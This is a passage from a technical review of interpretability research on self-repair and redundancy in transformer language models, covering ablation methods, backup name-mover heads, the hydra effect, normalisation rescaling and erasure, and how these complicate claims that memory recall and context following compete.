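# Self-repair and redundancy in language models, and what they mean for claims that rival processes compete

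## Overrides, rival processes and what removing a component measures

A language model continues a prompt by computing how probable each possible next word is, using its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Its answer can come from facts and phrases that training left in the weights and from facts and instructions in the prompt. These two sources usually agree, so researchers who want to know how a model combines them write prompts in which they disagree.

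One such prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The weights of most models favour Paris, but the prompt favours Rome. Another kind of prompt asks for a familiar saying with a different last word. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the winners, Memo Trap, has prompts that ask for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and then supply the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", which the proverb completes with "fonder". Memory recall means producing an answer from what the weights stored in training, and context following means producing it from what the current prompt states or asks. An override occurs when the output follows one of these sources although the other favours a different answer. Answering "fonder" overrides the prompt with memory, and answering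 "Rome" overrides memory with the prompt.

Either the prompt or a memorised answer can override the other. On the 936 Memo Trap prompts, most of the model families that McKenzie and colleagues tested in 2023 got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced the standard test for capitals in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, pairing 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) reran that test on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

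Changes to the surrounding text can easily shift whether a model follows a false statement in its prompt or gives the memorised answer. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In other model families, the same kind of filler often lowered that share. Rewording only the question changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

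### What a claim of rival processes asserts

A popular explanation of overrides is that two processes compete inside the model and one of them determines the output. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) state this view most plainly in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They use prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They argue that one mechanism recalls Apple, another copies Google from the earlier sentence, and the output depends on which becomes dominant.

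This claim requires three things. On the same prompt, one computation must raise the score of the memorised answer and another must raise the score of the prompt's answer. Weakening one must leave the other mostly unchanged. And the output must depend on their relative strength. A single computation could instead take in the whole prompt, determine whether the false first sentence is a stipulation or a mistake, and produce one answer accordingly. In that case "Rome" would still score higher than "Paris" on some prompts, but no separate process for "Paris" would have been overridden. Yu and colleagues themselves note that the false sentence makes the task ambiguous.

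Outputs alone do not decide between these accounts. A change of wording could strengthen one of two processes, or it could change how a single process reads the prompt. Outputs can, however, rule out competition with memory when the model never knew the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their models the same questions without the false statement. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, named the author of a book correctly 0% of the time, so they aren't overriding a remembered answer when they repeat the prompt's author. For capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time, and Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that these cases are a genuine competition. That conclusion seems too strong, because the check shows that the model can produce either answer but doesn't show whether two separate computations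 produce them.

Researchers look inside the model for parts that push it towards each answer, remove them, and observe how the output changes. What a removal measures depends on how the parts interact.

### How a transformer arrives at its next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use for many of their experiments, has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 entries each.

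A layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part holds several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head working at the last token of the prompt gives a weight to every token in the prompt, takes the weighted average of their vectors, multiplies it by its own matrix and adds the result to the last token's vector. In effect, it copies information from earlier positions to the last one. The MLP part works on one position at a time. It contains many units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and, when active, adds its own fixed vector.

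For the France prompt, this suggests that one head at the last position may copy "Rome" from the first sentence, while another may fetch "Paris" from the position of the word "France", where the model has information about the country. Yu and colleagues adopt this explanation from earlier work.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the running vector its usual name, the residual stream, and stressed that it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

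After the last layer come two more steps. A final normalisation divides the vector by a number σ that measures its overall size (in many models, the root mean square of its entries). Then the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and each comparison yields that token's logit, the score from which the probability comes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how the logit splits into one term per component. Write u(t) for the stored vector of token t, e for the starting vector at the last position, h for the output of a head there and m for the output of an MLP layer. Then

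logit(t) = [ e·u(t) + sum over all heads of h·u(t) + sum over all MLP layers of m·u(t) ] / σ

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. (Models differ in details of the normalisation, such as subtracting the mean first, but these fit into u(t) and leave the form of the equation alone.) The equation is a plain sum only as long as σ stays put. Since σ depends on the whole vector, taking one component away also rescales the contribution of every other.

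To get probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. For overrides the useful difference is the logit margin:

margin = logit(context answer) − logit(memory answer)

If Rome has a logit of 14 and Paris 12, the margin is +2, and Rome is about 7.4 times as probable as Paris. We can find each component's share of the margin by comparing its output with u(Rome) minus u(Paris). Yu and colleagues computed this share for every head and used it to pick out "memory heads" and "in-context heads". Li, Chen and Tong (2025) have since questioned these labels in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*.

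Outside the study of overrides, the margin often compares a different pair of tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied unfinished sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, where the missing last word should be "Mary". Their margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and it averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Much of what researchers know about compensation comes from this task, which contains no conflict between memory and prompt.

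### What an ablation puts in place of a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output and running the rest of the model. The replacement must be a vector, because later layers need one as input, and three choices are common. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

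Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for a head's output. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later components may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes both the constant and whatever the head did for this particular prompt. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies. What varies depends on the prompts chosen, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap. Averaging over capital-city prompts would similarly remove the specific answer, "Rome", and might well keep the fact that the answer is a city.

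Resample ablation has a different drawback, which is that it can give the model false information instead of only removing information. If the substitute output comes from a prompt that places London in Poland, a head that copied "Rome" now supplies "London". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation is supposed to measure. A single substitute can also be unrepresentative, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

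Spoofing can account for a large share of the damage measured when a component is ablated. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage to the model's predictions, reasoning that any damage beyond this minimum comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the minimum was 33% of the damage under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. So when zero ablation makes a head look important, most of the effect may come from the zeros. The choice of method also changes how components rank in importance, so it is worth checking which method each study of overrides used before comparing their numbers.

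### Direct effect and total effect

Suppose that a head has gone and the margin has moved. Two different quantities could describe the head's part in the answer.

The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit, with every other component held fixed. For a component with output c it is simply its term in the sum:

direct effect of c on t = c·u(t) / σ

with σ kept at its value from the intact run. No ablation is necessary to compute it. Researchers can also measure it by intervention, changing the component's output only along the direct route to the logits. Wang and colleagues do this with a technique they call path patching, although their direct route still runs through later MLP layers and freezes only the other heads, so their figure covers slightly more than the term above.

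The total effect is the change in the final logit when the component is ablated and later components are free to respond:

total effect of c on t = logit(t) with c ablated − logit(t) in the intact run

McGrath and colleagues define the total and direct effects of an ablation as interventions on a causal graph. For the total effect, they set the component to its replacement value and recompute everything after it. For the direct effect, they make the same replacement but hold every other component at its original output. Defined this way, the direct effect has a minus sign because it is the loss of the component's contribution. The difference between the two effects is the sum of the changes in later components, together with any change in σ.

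Before the experiments, the natural expectation was that the total effect would be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablating a head removes both what it adds to the logits and the input it gives to later components, and losing that input should make things worse. In an invented example for the France prompt, a head copies "Rome" with a direct effect of 3.0 on Rome's logit and none on Paris's, and we ignore changes in σ.

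| What later components do after the ablation | Rome | Paris | Margin | Change in Rome's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact run, no ablation) | 14.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 | |
| Nothing changes | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| An MLP layer that built on the head's output stops adding 1.0 to Rome | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| A later head adds 2.5 more to Rome than it did before | 13.5 | 12.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

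If nothing downstream changes, the total effect of removing the head equals the direct effect that is lost. If later components depended on the head, the total effect rises to 4.0. People had these two outcomes in mind, but the last row fits neither. There, the head supplied 3.0 of Rome's logit, more than the whole margin, yet removing it has a total effect of only 0.5 and the answer stays "Rome".

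Real models often behave like the last row. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. This is partly because a later attention layer sometimes contributes more once an earlier one is removed, which they named the hydra effect.

### The usual inference and its assumption

When ablating (removing) a head hardly changes a model's output, researchers usually conclude that the head does little. That conclusion follows if the rest of the model stays as it was. Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that if no later component depended on the head's output, the change in the logit would equal the change in the head's direct effect, and a small change would mean a small contribution.

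An ablation does not guarantee this condition. It keeps the weights of every other component fixed, as Li and Janson require of a proper ablation, but not their outputs. Each later head and MLP layer computes its output from a residual stream that now lacks the ablated component's contribution, and the same weights can give a very different result when their input changes.

The inference can also mislead in the other direction. A component early in the model may add almost nothing directly to any logit, but removing it may still do great damage because much of the later computation builds on it. A large total effect shows that the model depends on the component for that prompt, or that the replacement value did harm. It doesn't show whether the component promoted one of the answers.

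### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy and self-repair can both hide a component's contribution. Redundancy means that several components can supply the same contribution, whether or not any of them responds to a loss. Self-repair means that later computation changes in a way that offsets the lost direct effect. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two when they write that language models show "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations".

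Suppose the margin on the France prompt is again +2.0, and two heads each add 1.5 to Rome independently of each other. Ablating one head lowers the margin to +0.5. The model still answers "Rome", so a researcher who only counts answers may call the head unimportant, although measuring the logits would reveal its full effect of 1.5. Ablating both heads lowers the margin to −1.0 and changes the answer to "Paris". This is redundancy without self-repair, because nothing else in the model responded to the loss of the first head.

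With self-repair the logits mislead as well. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablating the head reduces that direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so something downstream has made up three fifths of the loss. In the redundancy example just given, the same formula gives −1.5 − (−1.5) = 0.

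The formula measures a net offset but not what produces it. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that different arrangements can have the same total effect. An early component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds a response to it. If the response is always −x, the later component cancels the early one, so the early component never influences the final output, which is zero with or without the ablation. If the response is zero while x is intact and u once x is missing, the early component supplies the whole output until it is removed, and the later component then replaces it. The final output is u with or without the ablation. The total effect is zero in both cases.

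Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. The two can have the same output, influence on the logits and effect when ablated alone. The difference appears only after the primary component is removed. Single ablations can therefore make the primary look weak, because the backup compensates for its removal, and make the backup look idle, because the primary is still there.

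Self-repair makes claims about overrides harder to test. Suppose a model answers "Rome", and a researcher wants to show that context overrode memory recall, which favored "Paris". The natural experiment is to ablate the heads that copy "Rome" and see whether its margin over "Paris" falls, then ablate the heads that fetch "Paris" and see whether the margin rises. If ablating the "Paris" heads barely changes the margin, memory recall may have been hardly active on this prompt, or it may have been fully active and later components replaced most of what the ablation removed. The same measurement is therefore compatible with opposite conclusions about which process won, which raises the question of whether removing heads can ever settle the matter.

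## How much language models compensate for removed heads and layers

Removing heads gives weaker evidence about which process determined the output when later components make up for more of the lost effect. Researchers could mostly ignore the problem if those components restored a tenth of the effect, but if they restored nearly all of it, an ablation that changes nothing would be almost worthless as evidence. Researchers have measured the amount restored mainly on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, and ordinary text in a range of models. None of these tests involve a conflict between the model's memory and the prompt, so the numbers apply only by analogy to cases where one overrides the other.

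### The name task and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues set out to explain, head by head, how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. These sentences name both people, repeat "John" and leave the model to supply "Mary". The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

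Their explanation has 26 heads and three main steps. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the last token, four heads use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, counting from zero).

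Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads copy names by multiplying the vector at each name by the head's matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. They then looked at which tokens the result would promote. For each of the three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which they call negative name movers, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

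When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers with mean ablation, the margin fell by only 5%, although a much larger drop would be expected.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that removed a majority of heads without catastrophic loss. But most of those heads contributed little to the task, whereas the three name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

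When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again after the ablation, they found that other heads had become the main contributors. They selected eight of these, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Each had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit. The negative name movers also helped preserve the margin, because they now lowered it less, and head 10.7 raised it.

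The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John" and copies that, and one attends to the second "John". Rushing and Nanda later observed that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names even when no heads have been ablated. So "backup" describes what a head does on this task after this particular ablation, and the same head may have a regular function elsewhere.

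Gong and colleagues remeasured the circuit in 2026 with their own prompts. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, or 11%, to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Without that increase of 1.11, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have fallen by about 1.4.

An increase in direct contribution doesn't prove that the backups preserve the answer, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11, presumably because other components respond when the backups cannot. Freezing a different set of eight heads, chosen with their own search method, lowered it by 0.90, so the original list probably omits some of the heads that contribute to the repair.

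Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head separately. If each head contributed independently, the two would be equal. The backups' response grows gradually as more of the three name movers are removed.

A description that fits the intact model can leave out self-repair entirely. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its margin was within 0.1 of the intact model's. The omission showed only when they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, because the full model kept much more of its margin. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin.

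### Whole layers on factual prompts

The behaviour could have been specific to the name task. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter language model built like Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, each made from a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he played professionally (baseball). The model has to recall the fact from memory, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it, so this is the closest of the three settings to one side of an override.

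They ablated an entire attention layer or MLP layer at the last token and followed the logit of whichever token the intact model ranked first. For each prompt they recorded the direct effect of every layer in the intact run, ablated one layer, and recorded the direct effects again. The compensatory effect of that ablation is

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

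The sum covers attention and MLP layers. When an attention layer is ablated, the MLP layer at the same depth counts as later because it runs next.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute far more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. The same two kinds of change occurred in the name task.

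How much later layers compensate depends on the depth of the ablated layer. Early layers have almost no direct effect, so there is little to restore. The very last layers have few later components that could compensate. For layers in between, a layer's direct effect predicts the compensation well, and McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship at each depth.

The slope in these fits measures how much of a removed layer's contribution the later layers made up. It was below one at every layer past the 13th. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had added 2.0 to the top token's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6. The variance explained measures how regular the compensation is. At layer 23 of 32, the line explains 92% of the variance, which means that the amount later layers made up rose very regularly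 with the layer's contribution on a prompt, not that they made up 92% of the loss.

This explains why a layer's direct and total effects correlated poorly except in the late layers. Ranking layers by how much their removal hurts gives a different order from ranking them by what they contribute. McGrath and colleagues also point out that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so the error from ranking by removal is largest for the components researchers most want to find.

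McGrath and colleagues' term "hydra effect" covers only part of this compensation. When they ablated earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response had become much more predictive. At layer 23, where compensation was most regular in the experiment, almost all of it came from MLP layers subtracting less rather than from one attention layer taking over from another, yet McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the hydra effect.

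Wang and colleagues had guessed that compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. The experiment ruled out that explanation, because DeepMind had trained this model without dropout and it still compensated.

The 70% figure is for the logit of one token, whereas an override depends on the difference between two tokens' logits. Later layers might restore most of the logit of "Paris" and also change the logit of "Rome", and we can't tell from the experiment how the difference would change. Still, a researcher who ablates a middle layer to weaken memory recall should expect an effect well under half the size of the layer's contribution.

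### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and used ordinary text, because removing a whole layer is drastic and the name sentences and factual prompts are narrow. For the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

For every token, Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair as the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the head's direct effect. They concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens and including the rest would mean averaging over noise.

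On those tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which is followed only by the final normalisation. But the repair was incomplete on average, and removing a head usually left a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

Self-repair also followed no simple rule. Rushing and Nanda write that their data immediately falsify any claim of the form "later components restore 70% of every late head". McGrath and colleagues' 70% is therefore an average over the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt, and researchers can't recover a component's real contribution by dividing the measured effect of its ablation by 0.3.

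Self-repair also varies within a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads, one in layer 20 and one in layer 22, showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount differed enormously from token to token. Another head in layer 20 had large direct effects on some tokens, but these effects had no clear relation to what happened when the head was removed.

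Sometimes the repair is larger than the loss, so removing the head raises the correct token's logit. Anyone looking only at the output would conclude that the head had been lowering that logit. Other times the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect, because later components depended on its output. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and leave it out of their study.

Self-repair percentages can mislead when direct effects are small. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and the logit rises by 0.04 when the head is removed. Self-repair is then 0.04 − (−0.01) = 0.05, which is 500% of the direct effect, even though the logit barely changed. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore select tokens with large direct effects and cap each percentage between 0 and 100, but they warn that both steps strongly affect the result. An average of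 30% after capping could mean that a mechanism restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss on three tokens in ten and none on the rest.

This variability may be a bigger problem for a study of overrides than the average amount of repair. Researchers often compare prompts that the model answered from memory with prompts that it answered from the context. If the amount of repair differs between the two groups, a head that contributes equally to both will appear to matter more in one of them.

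### Newer measurements and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the name task again to test whether repair changes with model size. They zeroed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit, starting with the largest contributors. They then compared the model's actual margin with the margin they would expect if nothing else responded, which is the original margin minus the direct contributions of the removed heads.

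In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. About half of this came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more, and a third from suppressing heads subtracting less. Removing many more heads still left the right name with a positive average margin over the wrong one, although simple subtraction predicted a negative margin.

To compare model sizes, they used six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order, and removed from each a set of heads whose combined direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. In the table of results, the percentages are calculated from the first two columns of numbers, and a negative loss means that the margin was higher after the ablation than before.

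| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss that remained | Share restored | Loss with selected backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than the whole loss, so an ablation study of the name task in any of them would make these heads look useless or harmful. The three larger models restored between a third and a half of the loss. A separate comparison at exactly 0.5 logits gave similar results, with the smallest model restoring about 0.55 and the largest about 0.12.

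The last column of the table is evidence that ablations do not become trustworthy as models grow. Freezing the main backup heads in the 12-billion-parameter model raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, so those heads were still compensating a good deal. The compensation was also spread across more heads. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in the largest model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that with so many heads responding, some of the changes may cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

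Size also doesn't explain the differences between studies. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% in its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored 32%. This gap could come from any of several differences between the two experiments: the task, the training, the logit they measure, and whether they remove heads or layers. None of the models in these experiments has more than 12 billion parameters, so the amount of repair in today's leading models is unknown.

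Gupta and colleagues also damaged ten heads in Pythia-410M without deleting them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers with a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. This is evidence that compensation is not just a reaction to a vector of zeros, which a model would never meet in normal use. With a better rounding method, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

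In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four more recent models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, changed.

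Of the 81 units, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the disturbance, 52 by offsetting the loss and 16 by adding to it. These counts don't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The counts also don't measure what share of the lost verdict the 52 units restored. But the experiment shows that offsetting responses are common in models several years newer than GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the word "repair", since most of these units already oppose the signal before the disturbance.

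### Where repair seems to be absent

Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda mention two kinds that don't seem to be repaired: previous-token heads and induction heads. A previous-token head passes information about each token to the next position. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated sequences: if the prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, it finds the "B" that followed the first "A" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

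If this is right, it matters for overrides, because induction is one of the simplest ways to copy an answer out of the prompt. If later components restored most of a lost memory signal but little of a lost induction signal, ablations would make context following look more important than memory recall, even when both had contributed equally.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that such heads may perform a task so basic that the model dedicates specific heads to it. Other tasks may be too complicated for several heads to perform independently, such as the work of the four heads in the name task that steer the name movers away from "John". Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of those four heads with their output on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", and later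 components did not correct the error. However, this replacement supplies false information, and later components might compensate better if the information were missing.

The evidence on previous-token and induction heads is much weaker. Rushing and Nanda call it anecdotal and give no figures, and their formula is poorly suited to measuring self-repair in these heads. A previous-token head works mainly by supplying information to later heads, so its direct effect on the logits is close to zero. Suppose removing it would lower the logit by 2.0 if nothing compensated, but another head supplies half of the missing information, so the logit falls by only 1.0. The formula gives −1.0 − 0 = −1.0, which counts as breakage even though half of the damage has been repaired. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that measuring only the repair of direct effects is a strong limitation of their work.

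Freezing avoids this difficulty because it measures how much a head's response contributes to the final output by any route. Gong and colleagues removed sets of heads of four kinds (name movers, the heads that steer them, induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens) and then froze each remaining head in turn. This tested whether the heads that become more important after the removal are also the ones that compensate for it. The rankings of heads by increased importance and by contribution to the repair agreed in 11 of 12 experiments, and on average for all four kinds, including induction heads.

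That result is weak evidence that some repair occurs for induction. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, and although it helps identify which heads tend to carry repair, it doesn't measure how much of the loss they restore. Gong and colleagues also searched eight models outside the GPT-2 family for heads that could complete an induction circuit. Their method found better candidates than random choice in all eight, but in three of them the model's next-strongest induction heads did at least as well. Much of the protection for induction may therefore come from several similar heads working all the time, which is redundancy and doesn't require a response to a loss.

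## What produces the compensation

Rushing and Nanda thought in 2024 that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, because it varies so much between heads and tokens. Ahmad and colleagues argued in 2026 that a single mechanism does explain it. The candidates are a change of scale in the final normalisation, later components that stop subtracting what the ablated component used to write, backup heads that do its work, and a fixed opposition between components that an ablation relaxes. These mechanisms have different consequences for overrides. For example, a backup head gives the model another way to reach an answer, whereas a change of scale does not.

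### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Just before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by σ, a measure of the stream's size. Rushing and Nanda showed that this division alone can hide the removal of a head. Take a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, and write S for σ in the intact run and S′ for σ after the ablation. Removing the head changes the sum that makes up the logit by the change in its direct effect, and the model then divides by S′ instead of S:

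new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.300 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.3) = −0.306. The logit falls by only 0.006, so a 2% change in scale offsets 98% of the head's direct effect.

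This repair depends on S′ being smaller than S, which it usually is. Components that promote the same token tend to write similar vectors, so removing one of them shortens the sum. Replacing one with its output on an unrelated text usually shortens the sum too, because the replacement rarely points the same way. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M contributed most. S′ was smaller than S on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

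Rescaling affects the logit margin much less. If "Rome" has a logit of 15 and "Paris" 13, the margin is 2. After the same ablation of a head that promoted "Rome", the new logits are 14.994 and 13.26, and the margin is 1.734. The margin has fallen by 0.266, close to the 0.3 it would have lost without rescaling, because rescaling raised "Paris" nearly as much as it raised "Rome". Rescaling also can't reverse a margin, since it multiplies every logit by the same positive number. Rescaling is therefore a serious problem for studies that follow a single logit but a minor one for studies that follow a margin, unless the two answers are many logits apart.

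Rushing and Nanda estimated the size of this repair at about 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They describe the figure as 30% of self-repair in some places, but in their appendix it is 30% of a head's direct effect, with each token's value limited to between 0 and 100%. These can differ a lot. If later computation restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

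Ahmad and colleagues found almost no role for normalisation in their experiments on true and false statements. They studied one strongly responding neuron in each of three models and calculated that a change of scale could produce at most 4.5% of its response, or at most 0.6% when they kept the disturbance within the range of natural activations. The neurons also switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which multiplying by a positive number cannot do.

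The two results are compatible. Ahmad and colleagues replaced an activation with its value on an opposite statement, so their intervention put a new signal into the residual stream and had no particular tendency to shrink the stream. They write that their bound does not transfer to deletions. They also measured a margin, which rescaling affects less. A researcher who deletes heads can avoid the rescaling problem by holding σ at its original value, as Rushing and Nanda recommend.

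### Erasure and copy suppression

Some later components subtract part of what earlier ones wrote. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they contribute 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. By the usual formula, self-repair is the difference, 0.7.

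In erasure, the small effect of ablating the head is accurate, because the head added a net of only 0.3 to the intact model's final logit. Its direct effect overstated its importance. When a backup head compensates, the direct effect is a fair measure of the original head's contribution to the intact model, and ablation understates it. Rushing and Nanda also require a causal link between the head and the neuron for erasure. If a third component drove both, their outputs would cancel in the intact model, but removing the head wouldn't stop the neuron.

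McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examining the tokens on which that layer repaired most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so an analysis of whole layers would have missed this neuron's effect.

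A few neurons can produce much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that repaired most restored at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons that contribute most can differ between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Freezing the neurons that compensate on one set of prompts may therefore leave most of the repair on another set intact. Many other neurons also made small changes that largely cancelled out, so erasure by a few neurons is only part of what the last layer does.

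Attention heads can erase too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that lower the right answer in the name task. They found that it does the same kind of thing on ordinary text, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
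2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

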